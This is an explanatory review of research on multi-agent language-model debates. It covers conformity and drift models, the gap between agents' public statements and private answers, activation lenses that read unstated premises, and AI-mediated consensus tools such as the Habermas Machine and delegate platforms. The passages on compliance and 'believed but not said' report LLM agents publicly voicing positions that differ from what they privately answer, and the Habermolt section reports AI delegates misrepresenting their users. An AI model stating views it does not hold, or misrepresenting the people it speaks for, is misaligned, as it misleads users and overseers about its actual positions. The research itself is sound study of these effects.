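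The drift comes from reducing a belief to a choice. If all agents start undecided and send their full probabilities, nothing changes, because every listener hears exactly what it already believes. Tanaka measures agreement with polarisation, the sum of the squared average probabilities, which equals 1 at consensus and 1/K when a group is evenly undecided among K options. In an undecided group of N agents whose messages contain m draws, the expected increase at the first step is:

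α² (1 − 1/K) / (mN²)

Doubling the number of agents should therefore cut early drift per interaction to a quarter, and doubling the number of draws per message should halve it. The number of interactions needed for consensus should grow with the square of the number of agents.

Tanaka tested these predictions with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Groups of 2 to 32 agents repeatedly named an object with one of three meaningless five-letter labels, and each agent remembered the last ten labels it had seen. Early drift fell roughly as 1/N², and the time to consensus grew roughly as N². In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents, drift also fell roughly as 1/m. The evidence is limited because there were only five runs for each model and group size. The average times exclude runs that did not reach consensus within 30 interactions per agent, so they probably understate how long the largest groups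 need.

Most debates also include some preference that the agents share, if only from their training. Tanaka represents this with a leaning h, which multiplies the odds that a speaker names an option by e^h. When h is small, an option with starting share p wins with a probability of approximately:

(1 − e^(−2Γp)) / (1 − e^(−2Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α

As h approaches zero, this becomes p, the result for random copying. The table applies the formula to the housing debate, with invented values of α = 0.2, one draw per message and a leaning that changes the odds by about 2%:

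| Group | No leaning | Leaning against the minority's position | Leaning towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 favour deregulation | 29% | 16% | 44% |
| 20 of 70 favour deregulation | 29% | less than 0.01% | 98% |

A preference that is too weak to decide the outcome among seven agents can almost completely determine it among seventy. Tanaka found the same pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between the labels "Dog" and "Cat". Results varied widely between runs in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. If a minority position always disappears in a large simulation, the cause may therefore be a slight leaning in the underlying model, even if no argument was persuasive.

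These experiments leave agents nothing to argue about. A later version of the paper, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adds a prompt about a city's budget with several defensible plans. This is closer to a debate about housing, but the plans have neutral codes, so agents still have little reason to defend one on principle.

For a debate with real content, an experimenter could run many seven-agent discussions with two supporters of deregulation and many with five. If agents copied each other at random, deregulation would win 2/7 of the first set and 5/7 of the second, for a total of one. A higher total would mean that something favours deregulation, either the model's own leaning or better arguments. Repeating both sets with agents that exchange only their choices would show how much the arguments contribute.

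### A threshold for biased consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asks when a small shared leaning becomes a consensus. Her model comes from the physics of magnets, in which many small parts align with their neighbours. Each agent chooses between two options, coded +1 and −1, and M is the average choice. With N agents that each see a fraction ρ of the others, the next round's average is approximately:

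M(next) = tanh[(λρN × M + b) / T]

Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms, b is the leaning of the underlying model and T is the amount of randomness. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. For small values, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so when b = 0 each round multiplies a small imbalance by λρN/T. The imbalance shrinks if this factor is below 1, but if it is above 1, the imbalance grows until nearly all agents agree.

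A majority of five out of seven has a 71% share. Ignoring random variation, its expected share changes as follows:

| Round | λρN/T = 0.5 | λρN/T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 61% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 94% |
| 3 | 53% | 97% |

Above the threshold, the minority almost disappears within three rounds. Below it, the minority grows, but only because the agents increasingly choose at random. Raising the temperature may therefore preserve the number of minority answers even if no agent stays committed to them. Detecting this requires tracking whether each agent keeps its position, not just counting how many agents hold each one.

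The threshold is sharp only in very large groups, and in groups of the usual size the model predicts a gradual change. Okawa tested this with 11 models on tasks without a correct answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I, or deciding whether Jane or John should get a management role. The agents saw one another's choices and then updated their own. Even a weak initial preference led to near-unanimity at low temperatures but usually not at higher ones, and the transition was gradual.

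More realistic tasks gave similar results. At a temperature of 0.1, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents building share portfolios agreed on a heavy concentration in the United States. Groups of six GPT-3.5 agents compared answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and came to favour those from GPT-3.5, their own model. In both tasks, the biased consensus formed within one or two rounds of interaction.

Groups that mixed different models agreed less than groups of identical agents. On the letter task, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three identical agents, and from −0.5 to 0.2 when GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek formed a group. A model fitted only to the identical groups closely predicted the mixed group's result. In this task, at least, averaging agents with different leanings and degrees of conformity is enough to explain the weaker agreement, without any agent defending a principle.

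Agents can also agree at a low temperature without conforming. If λ is zero, the formula becomes tanh(b/T), which also approaches 1 as T falls. A model with a slight preference will then give the same answer nearly every time, so seven copies will agree without reading each other's messages. Okawa estimated negative conformity for the GPT models, meaning that those agents tended to move away from their peers. A shared preference can explain a consensus among such agents, but the threshold can't. The rise in bias after the first round is better evidence that interaction contributed. Having the same agents answer repeatedly at the same temperature without messages would show how much of that rise depends on peers.

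## Stated agreement and what the agent still represents

A no-peer control can show that the group caused an agent to change its answer, but not whether the agent still holds its original view. In the housing debate, the two supporters of deregulation might say they agree with rent control while still favouring deregulation. Social psychologists call this public compliance, as distinct from private acceptance, in which a person also comes to hold the group's view.

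Asch's experiments show why behaviour alone can't distinguish compliance from a real change of mind. He seated one student among several confederates and asked everyone to name aloud the line that matched another in length. On most trials, the confederates all gave the same obviously wrong answer. Students tested alone almost never made mistakes, but those in the group gave the confederates' answer on about a third of those trials. In interviews afterwards, some said they had come to think the majority was right, while others had seen the right answer but not wanted to stand out. Far fewer students conformed when they could write their answers privately, which suggests much of the agreement was compliance.

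### Asking in private before and after

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*. They assigned different nationalities to GPT-3.5-Turbo agents in groups of five and asked them questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent answered privately before and after a group debate.

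| Starting opinions | Agent's side | Changed its private answer | Kept it, but had voiced another view in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | All five | 14.5% | 84% |
| Four to one | The four | 31.3% | 77% |
| Four to one | The one | 46.0% | 73% |
| Three to two | The three | 31.3% | 79% |
| Three to two | The two | 43.5% | 72% |

(The last column gives shares of the agents that kept their private answer.)

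Lone dissenters changed their private answers more often than the four agents they faced did, but only by about 15 percentage points. Having an ally made little difference, whereas a single ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments.

The last column should measure compliance, since these agents voiced one view in the debate but gave a different one in private both before and after. Baltaji and colleagues write that lone dissenters did this about half the time, although the paper's figures show 73%. The rate was higher, at 84%, in groups that agreed from the start and so had no opposing majority to appease. The measure therefore probably picks up something besides compliance, possibly mistakes by the assistant model that summarised the agents' remarks, which the paper lists as a limitation.

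In later studies, the agent's instructions include its private opinion. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, built 100 scenarios in which 16 of 20 agents privately oppose a policy that seems popular. In one, a homeowners' association wants to phase out petrol leaf blowers, and the 16 think the deadline is too soon and will raise costs. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents conformed in public. YS had instructed them to fit in and described the policy as popular, but 52% to 92% still conformed after YS removed both from the instructions.

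The scoring relied on keywords and counted neutral statements as conforming. Human raters found about 12 points more conformity than the keyword scoring showed, so by their standard the method doesn't seem to have inflated the figure. Still, a neutral statement is not an endorsement, as when an opponent only asks how the costs will be shared.

A more serious gap is that YS asked the agents for their own opinions only before the discussion. Afterwards, agents on three of the models estimated what share of the others were opposed. Their average estimates ranged from 42% with Kimi-K2.7 to 66% with GPT-4o-mini, below the true figure of 80%. These estimates don't show whether the agents had changed their own minds. Asking for their opinions again might not have shown this either, because each agent's private opinion stayed in its instructions and the agent could have repeated it.

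Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, isolated the effect of public voting on conformity. They gave a model a private preference, such as displaying an apple rather than a banana, and told it that its peers preferred the banana. The model then voted in either a named or an anonymous ballot. The peers' opinions were the same in both, so any extra conformity in the named ballot must come from the vote being public. Four of six models conformed more in the named ballot. GPT-5.1 did so only when the prompt added that the vote would affect its evaluation or that the group would keep working together. Choosing fruit involves no principle, so the effect may differ where a preference rests on a value.

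### Private answers in every round

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri and colleagues made two separate calls to each agent in every round, one for its public statement and one for a private answer. They looked at rounds in which an agent's previous private answer differed from the majority's. If the agent then stated the majority's answer, they counted it as withholding dissent. If its new private answer also matched the majority's, they counted it as internalising that answer.

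They also derived how a small minority with the right answer changes from round to round. Its size is multiplied by:

Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

Here c is the rate of withholding, a is the share of withholding agents that internalise, and γ is the net rate at which agents who voice their view and reconsider move towards the right answer. A question of value has no right answer. If reconsidering favours neither side, γ is zero and Λ is 1 − ca. With invented values of c = 0.5 and a = 0.4, the minority loses 20% of its holders per round, and about half remain after three rounds. If a is zero instead, every holder keeps its view in private, although only half voice it.

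In this formula, private change follows public agreement, but Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found agents that changed their answers in private without agreeing in public. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while three of them kept asserting the same false answer. The other seven gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In the remaining cases they mostly hedged or avoided the point. A transcript can therefore overstate support for a position, because its holders may have dropped it without saying so.

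A private answer may also just summarise the conversation. To check this, Huang and colleagues asked the agents again at the end for their own view rather than an answer based on the discussion. The agents repeated 86.4% of their false answers. The result was the same when the researchers hid which earlier messages were the agent's own. However, the wording of a question that promises secrecy can still affect the answer.

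### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou's *Silent Dissent* tries to determine whether an agent that gives in to a unanimous majority still represents the reason for its original answer. It uses two-hop facts, in which one fact leads to another. For example, to complete the sentence "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model must get from the Sagrada Familia to Spain, and from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the bridge, and it appears nowhere in the conversation.

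The agent first completes the sentence alone. Three scripted peers, like Asch's confederates, then all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". That answer comes from another fact whose bridge is Italy, which the peers don't mention either. A moderator asks the agent to complete the sentence again. If it now answers "Rome", Ni and Zou look for Spain in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

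A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every position in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the scores determine what it writes next. A "lens" applies a similar conversion to an earlier layer. The result is a ranked list of words from a stage at which the model would normally produce none. *Silent Dissent* compares two lenses:

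logit lens: W · norm(h)

Jacobian lens: W · norm(J · h)

Here, h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, norm rescales it, and W converts the result into scores for the vocabulary. The logit lens treats the chosen layer as if it were the last. The Jacobian lens first multiplies h by J, which estimates how changes at the chosen layer affect the last layer on average. This makes it better than the logit lens at finding words that the model is close to using but has not written.

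Ni and Zou count a hit if the bridge is among the top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They subtract the hit rate for a control entity, such as another country unrelated to the conversation, and average over layers chosen in advance. If Spain is a hit in 90% of readings and Peru in 5%, the score is 0.85.

### What remained readable after an agent gave in

The table shows how often agents gave in to three peers and how readable the original bridge was in the agents that gave in. For the last two columns, Ni and Zou replaced the agent's first answer with a note saying that it had submitted one.

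| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the first answer was visible, the bridge was clearly readable in three of the four models. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 on the same cases. The 0.85 figure comes from only 54 cases because Qwen3.5-4B rarely gave in.

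Giving in weakened the bridge. When the agents gave in, the bridge's score fell to a fraction of its level on the same questions when the peers agreed with the agent: 89% for Qwen3.5-4B, 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma and 6% for Llama. The agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models. Many of these agents were therefore probably not just repeating the majority's answer while their own view stayed the same.

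The Sagrada Familia example is also easier than the questions on which agents usually gave in. In three of the models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital city. Nearly all the evidence comes from other questions, such as which country a person's birthplace is in.

To test whether the bridge still mattered, Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their activations towards it. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and for Gemma and Llama the push had no effect. In the Qwen models, the bridge could still lead back to the original answer. This analysis was exploratory, and Ni and Zou selected the strength after they knew the results.

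### The effect of seeing one's own earlier answer

Hiding the first answer raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. Most of its apparent independence, the highest of the four models, came from being able to read what it had written. Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found the same anchoring with a single adviser. They asked Gemma 3 12B for the latitude of a city, gave it advice from a fictional second model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When it could see its first answer and the adviser gave no advice, it never changed its answer.

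A minority agent may keep its position because its value still supports that position or because its earlier statement is in the prompt. Running the debate both with that statement visible and with it hidden would separate these explanations. The visible version is closer to how most systems work, since agents usually keep a record of the conversation. But if a position survives only when the statement is visible, a system that shortens or summarises old messages could lose it.

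Hiding the answer also changes what the bridge scores mean, because a model with "Madrid" in its prompt can infer Spain from its own answer. On questions where Qwen3.5-4B gave in under both conditions, hiding the answer lowered its score by 0.44, so part of the 0.85 came from having the answer visible. The bridge was still readable in all four models with the answer hidden. It was even readable, with scores of 0.21 to 0.50, in agents that had heard the peers before giving any answer.

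Those agents had no earlier position to abandon. A model that reads about the Sagrada Familia may work out that it is in Spain whether or not it has ever given Madrid as its answer. Ni and Zou therefore conclude that an agent that gives in can still compute the premise from the question, but they don't claim that it believes the premise. The term "silent dissent" suggests that the agent is holding back a view, which this evidence doesn't show.

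### Failed checks and negative results

Ni and Zou first tried to read an agent's preferred answer directly, as a letter in a multiple-choice question. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report, regardless of what they thought. The method should still have detected each agent's own letter, but that letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Among agents that gave in to peers, it ranked first in only about 6% of cases. Without the check, this low rate would have looked like proof that the peers had persuaded nearly all of those agents.

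The bridge score has the same limit. When a coordinator ordered agents to state the wrong answer, the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other models. An agent that only has to repeat an answer doesn't need to work out its own. So although a high score shows that the premise is present, a low one doesn't show that the agent has abandoned it. Llama's score, for example, rose from 0.03 to 0.25 once its first answer was hidden.

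Other parts of the programme also failed. Ni and Zou planned an extension to facts that link through a person, but it didn't meet their criteria, and they never ran the main test. They predicted that agents would represent the bridge more strongly if they had answered before, but found this only in Gemma. In free debates among three copies of a model, a vote based on activations was slightly less accurate than one based on stated answers in the first round after the initial answers. This was true for every model (for example, 0.71 against 0.76 for Qwen3.5-4B).

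The scores also depend on the cutoff. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, Qwen3.5-4B's score falls to 0.12 and the others fall to zero. With the top 500, the four scores are 0.70, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.21. The method is better at detecting a trace of a premise than at measuring how much of the premise is left.

### From facts to values

Applying this method to values would be considerably harder. A lens can be used to look for the word "Spain", but no single word stands for "quick, measurable results", and a word such as "security" could refer to a tenant's lease, a pension or the police. Searching for several related words would find more, but many of them would appear in any discussion of housing, whatever the agent valued.

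The experiment also relies on nobody mentioning the bridge. In most tests of values, the experimenter writes the value into the agent's instructions, and a debate about values will name them constantly, so a lens might pick up a word the agent has just read. The lens could also miss a value the agent still holds. In Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, merely mentioning another bridge lowered the original bridge's score about as much as giving in did, even though the agents kept their answers. A reading for "autonomy" could also fall because the others had been talking about safety.

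Even a clear reading of the activations would be weak evidence of the agent's reasons, because several different values can support deregulation, whereas Spain has only one capital, Madrid. Finding one of these values in the activations wouldn't show that the agent made its choice because of it.

A direction in the activations might track an agent's value better than a single word does. Bito and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B with and without a named ballot and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference represents the effect of publicity without depending on any particular token. An experimenter could similarly compare activations with and without an assigned value, then check whether the resulting direction was still present after a debate. But the subtraction would also capture any other difference between the two prompts, including vocabulary. Before using the direction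 to measure whether the value survives, the experimenter would have to show that pushing the activations along it changes the agent's choices on unrelated questions where the value matters.

### Three kinds of evidence

Asking an agent again in private can show that its answer depends on its audience. This is the easiest test available, and it works with models whose activations are inaccessible. The results can mislead because the agent may repeat its instructions, its earlier answer or the conversation. The test also needs a control without peers.

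A transfer test, like the one about the flatmates' loan, can show whether an agent's value still affects its decisions in a new case. Suppose that after the housing debate the agent must decide whether a hospital should replace a slow but reliable booking system just before winter. An agent that values quick results has reason to replace it, while one that values stability has reason to wait. The result could be misleading if the underlying model tends to choose one option whatever value it is assigned, or if the agent doesn't see the case as involving that value, so several cases would be more reliable than one.

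Unlike either behavioural test, reading an agent's activations can show that it is processing a position it doesn't state. This doesn't establish that the agent endorses the position, and failing to find the position in the activations is weak evidence that the agent has lost it.

For a minority value position, the private answer and the new case are most informative together. If an agent that valued quick results has publicly joined the supporters of rent control, there are four possible outcomes:

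| Private answer on housing | Judgement in the hospital case | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Deregulation | Still favours quick results | The agent complied in public and kept both its position and its value |
| Rent control | Still favours quick results | It changed its position but kept its value |
| Deregulation | Now favours stability | It repeats its old position, but the value behind it has weakened |
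| Rent control | Now favours stability | It gave up both |

Only the last row would justify saying that the agent abandoned its minority value position as a whole, and only if agents that had not debated still favoured quick results in the hospital case.

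## Consensus statements for human groups: the Habermas Machine

People who disagree sometimes need a single text that all of them can accept, such as a recommendation to a city council. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes such texts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant communicates privately with the system and never with the others, so a dissenter's view reaches them only through the statements the system writes.

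### From five opinions to one statement

A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant writes a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with a reason.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. It is a version of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, trained further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
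4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several finalists.
5. The participants rank the finalists themselves, and the same rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank these too.
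7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they had no critique phase. In their final choices, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time.

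If none of the 16 candidate statements contains a minority view, that view drops out before anyone votes, because ranking can only choose among the candidates. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the system had no mechanism to make the candidates diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates. They also warn that the model that predicts rankings may get them wrong for people from under-represented groups or people who struggle to put their views into words.

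The voting rule is a further risk. The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that wins all its comparisons wins the vote. Suppose four of five participants rank a statement first and the fifth ranks it last. It wins every comparison four to one, however the fifth person ranks the others. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, therefore consider the rule unsuitable for finding common ground. They propose giving each group veto power in proportion to its size. One person in five could block any statement they rank below more than 80% of the candidates, or their bottom three out of 16. In their tests on preferences simulated with ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard.

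### The weight of a minority opinion

To measure how much minorities influenced the statements, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to convert every text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they also converted one sentence that agrees ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and one that disagrees. The line between those two vectors is the position axis, and they scored each opinion and statement by where it falls along that axis.

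They then looked for the mixture of participants' scores that best predicts the score of the group's statement. In simplified form:

statement score = (1 − w) × average majority score + w × average minority score

Here w is the minority's weight. A proportional weight equals the minority's share of the group, which is 20% in a group split four to one. Suppose the axis runs from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), four supporters of rent control average 0.8, and one opponent scores 0.3. A statement that scores 0.70 then gives the opponent a weight of 20%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

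In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. If the weight grew by the same ratio in groups split four to one, it would go from 20% to about 25%, and the statement on rent control would move from 0.70 to 0.675, a small shift in the opponent's favour.

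Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority. This is plausible, but the calculation uses the participants' original opinions, not their critiques, so it doesn't show whether the revision addressed the minority's objections. Chooi and colleagues also point out that the weight is an average over many groups. An average of 0.29 could include groups in which the minority had no influence.

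### Close to the minority, but without its reason

A statement can score close to a minority's text and still leave out its central claim. Suppose the lone opponent of rent control wrote that looser zoning would add homes sooner, and compare two invented revisions:

- "We support rent control, although any such policy has drawbacks and the city should introduce it with care."
- "We support rent control, although some of us believe that looser zoning would add homes sooner."

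Both are less enthusiastic than the majority's opinions, so they could both score 0.675. The council can learn what the opponent wants and why only from the second. The first makes the majority's position milder, which the formula counts as minority influence.

The error can also go the other way, because a statement that firmly backs rent control and then reports the opponent's reason in full might score nearer to the majority. The axis measures position, and only approximately. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with participants' own ratings of their positions, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves a new framing that no mixture of the original opinions captures.

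Human readers gave a less favourable result. Tessler and colleagues asked 155 outside raters to compare the machine's statements with those of the human mediators. The raters judged the machine's statements better at capturing the majority's perspective, but their ratings showed no significant difference between the two sets in whether the statements included the minority's view.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a more direct check called knockout regeneration. The system regenerates the statement without one person's contribution, and any clause that disappears probably depended on it. As with the no-peer control, the experimenter would also have to regenerate the statement with nothing removed, to see how often the clause disappears by chance.

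A knockout shows that an opinion changed the statement, but the change might again be only a milder tone. To test whether the dissenter's value is in the statement, one could give the statement to people who have not seen the opinions and ask them what the dissenter wanted and why. Readers of the first revision above could not answer these questions.

### Endorsement and the minority's own ratings

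Participants also rated how far they personally agreed with each statement. The main text of the 2024 article reports these ratings for whole groups and not separately for minority members, so readers can learn little about minority members' agreement from them. If four people rate a statement 6 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 2, the average is still 5.2. The preference for revised statements has the same limit. With minorities at 29%, even a preference of 68% could come entirely from the majority. That is unlikely because the revisions moved towards the minority, but only separate figures could rule it out.

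A score for the worst-served participant would avoid this problem. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses one to compare the original machine's statements with those of other methods, on scenarios from the same dataset. It calculates each statement's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text, separately for each participant and keeps only the worst value. The other participants' values therefore can't hide a lone dissenter's, as they could in an average. But the score is still a model's estimate, and the dissenter didn't rate the statement.

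*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) does report how minority members felt when an AI system spoke for them, though in a rather different setting. In its experiment, 96 people in South Korea made corporate decisions in groups of three seniors and one junior. When the system relayed the juniors' views as messages, the juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they came from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. Juniors were more satisfied when the system raised its own counterarguments to the emerging consensus. The Habermas Machine has no seniors and no live discussion, so its participants may react differently, but a view can still appear in a text without affecting the people who read it.

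Even a high rating from a dissenter would not show that the statement contains the dissenter's value. People can agree with a sentence because it says nothing they object to. Tessler and colleagues note that some may also endorse a statement that doesn't match their view because they consider the process fair. In the surveys after each round, participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion 30.1% of the time, but 66.6% of the time they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. So in more than a third of cases, people preferred the group's words without reporting any move towards the group. They may have done so because the statement expressed their view well or only because it was better written.

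### How positions moved

Participants rated their positions before and after the session. The group was divided at the start in about 77% of rounds. The majority then grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of participants, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Tessler and colleagues take the fact that some minorities grew as a sign that the statements did not simply favor the majority.

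The comparison is less reassuring after accounting for how many people on each side could switch. If each person in a group split four to one had a 10% chance of changing sides at random, the minority would grow in about 31% of groups and the majority in about 7%, because the majority has more members who could leave. In the experiments, however, the majority grew more often than the minority. Some of that growth may have come from people who began neutral, but minority members were probably still much more likely to switch than majority members.

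In a comparison condition, participants read and rated one another's opinions without a group statement, and agreement did not change, so reading other people's views was not enough to cause the convergence. Groups also seemed to converge in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the machine.

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people moved towards the majority because they had read many majority-leaning statements, and found no relationship. However, they counted a statement as majority-leaning only if it fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. In a group split four to one, the median opinion normally belongs to a member of the majority, so a statement could argue for the majority's position without counting as majority-leaning. The test could therefore easily miss an effect.

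### Consensus as an aim

The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, according to Tessler and colleagues, proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Zaghouani reports Volpe's (2025) objection that Habermas did not want deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Volpe reads consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discourse, and argues that a system that optimises for agreement may conflict with participants' autonomy in communicating.

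The dispute matters for minorities because it changes what counts as success. Deliberation that leaves a dissenter unconvinced falls short if the aim is agreement. It may still succeed if the aim is for people to justify their views to each other, provided that the others had to answer the dissenter's objection. In the Habermas Machine they never have to, since a critique goes to the system and the other participants see at most its effect on the next draft. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog article from Communications of the ACM, makes the related argument that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

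Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, object mainly to treating the Habermas Machine's statements as decisions. They argue that a group's collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedure used to find it. The Habermas Machine adds guesswork because it predicts how people would rank most of the candidate statements instead of asking them. Revel and Pénigaud think such outputs can guide a group's reflection but should never be binding.

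The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues accepts much of this. It describes the system's statements as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject, and defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement could even take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The paper also suggests that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minorities. These answers meet the objection fairly well for a system that reports disagreement. The 2024 version could do this but was not trained to. Its training rewarded statements that participants endorsed, and Tessler and colleagues warn that in large groups this might produce short, bland statements.

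To reach larger groups, they suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table, then look for agreement among tables and among clusters of tables. Whether a minority view survives would depend heavily on who sits together. If 100 people oppose rent control and one sits at each table, all 100 statements will probably favour it, leaving no opposing statement at the next level. If the same people fill ten tables, ten statements will oppose it. Residents could inspect the lower-level statements, so the view might survive in the record, but random seating would put most minorities close to the first case.

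### Delegates in place of people

On the platform *Habermolt*, AI delegates can deliberate in place of their users. Each delegate interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and joins discussions on its own schedule. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks the statements that other delegates have proposed. The winner is chosen from these rankings by the Schulze method. When *Habermolt*'s developers analysed the platform, 159 delegates had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

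This adds a stage at which a minority view can disappear, because the delegate's opinion may not include it. The developers compared opinions within each deliberation using cosine similarity, which is higher for texts with more similar vectors. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same words. Opinions based on longer memories were slightly more alike.

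The most likely explanation is that the delegates fill gaps with what the underlying model tends to say, much as the personas in Atif and colleagues' experiment often failed to express their assigned values from the start. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Similarity between delegates is also only indirect evidence of gap-filling, because delegates should agree when their users do.

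Users can correct their delegates, and each week they receive an email with an action to review that a model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users with a delegate hosted on the platform revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting a delegate's memory affects only future discussions, and opinions it has already submitted stay the same unless the user revises each one.

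Even a faithfully represented opinion may not be reflected in the result. A delegate that finds an important position missing can propose a statement for it, which should help minorities, but the platform first places the new statement in the middle of every earlier delegate's ranking, regardless of what that delegate thinks of it. The data contain only one ranking per delegate in each deliberation, which suggests that delegates rarely if ever went back to move new statements. If so, a minority statement proposed late would keep a middling rank from every earlier delegate.

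The developers also tested how well ten methods of producing a statement represented the delegates. For each delegate, an LLM judge compared a method's statement with one that a single model call had written, and the score is the share of delegates for whom the method's statement won:

| Method | Judge: GPT-5.4-mini | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own method | 62% | 93% |
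| One model call, told to be specific | 26% | 87% |
| Candidates built on distinctive minority positions, ranked by delegates | 14% | 23% |

The platform's own method did best with both judges. However, the judges disagree so widely about the second method that the scores are hard to trust, and no user rated any of the statements. The score also pools all delegates, so a statement that ignores the dissenter in a group of four against one can still score 80%. Statements built on minority positions would be expected to score poorly on such a measure, so their poor result doesn't show that they represented minorities badly.

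*Habermolt* cites a stricter standard from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which a delegate represents a person if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person present. This standard is too weak for minorities. If a delegate that supports rent control replaces the only person in the group who opposes it, a majority vote comes out the same, so the delegate meets the standard even though it misrepresents its user's view.

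A test therefore has to check the delegate and the result separately. To check the delegate, users could write their own answer before seeing the delegate's, then try to pick the delegate's out of several. If they do no better than chance, the delegate has not captured what distinguishes them. To check the result, the experimenter could rerun the process without that delegate and ask the user whether anything that disappears from the statement was the part that mattered to them.

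## Summaries and selections from large consultations

The Habermas Machine writes for groups of about five people, but a public consultation can receive thousands of comments. The officials who run it will mostly read a condensed version, so a minority value position must survive in that version to influence them. A language model can summarise the comments in its own words, or an algorithm can select a handful of the participants' own statements. Summaries are easier to read, but some selection methods mathematically guarantee representation for groups above a certain size.

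### A benchmark of 3,000 opinions

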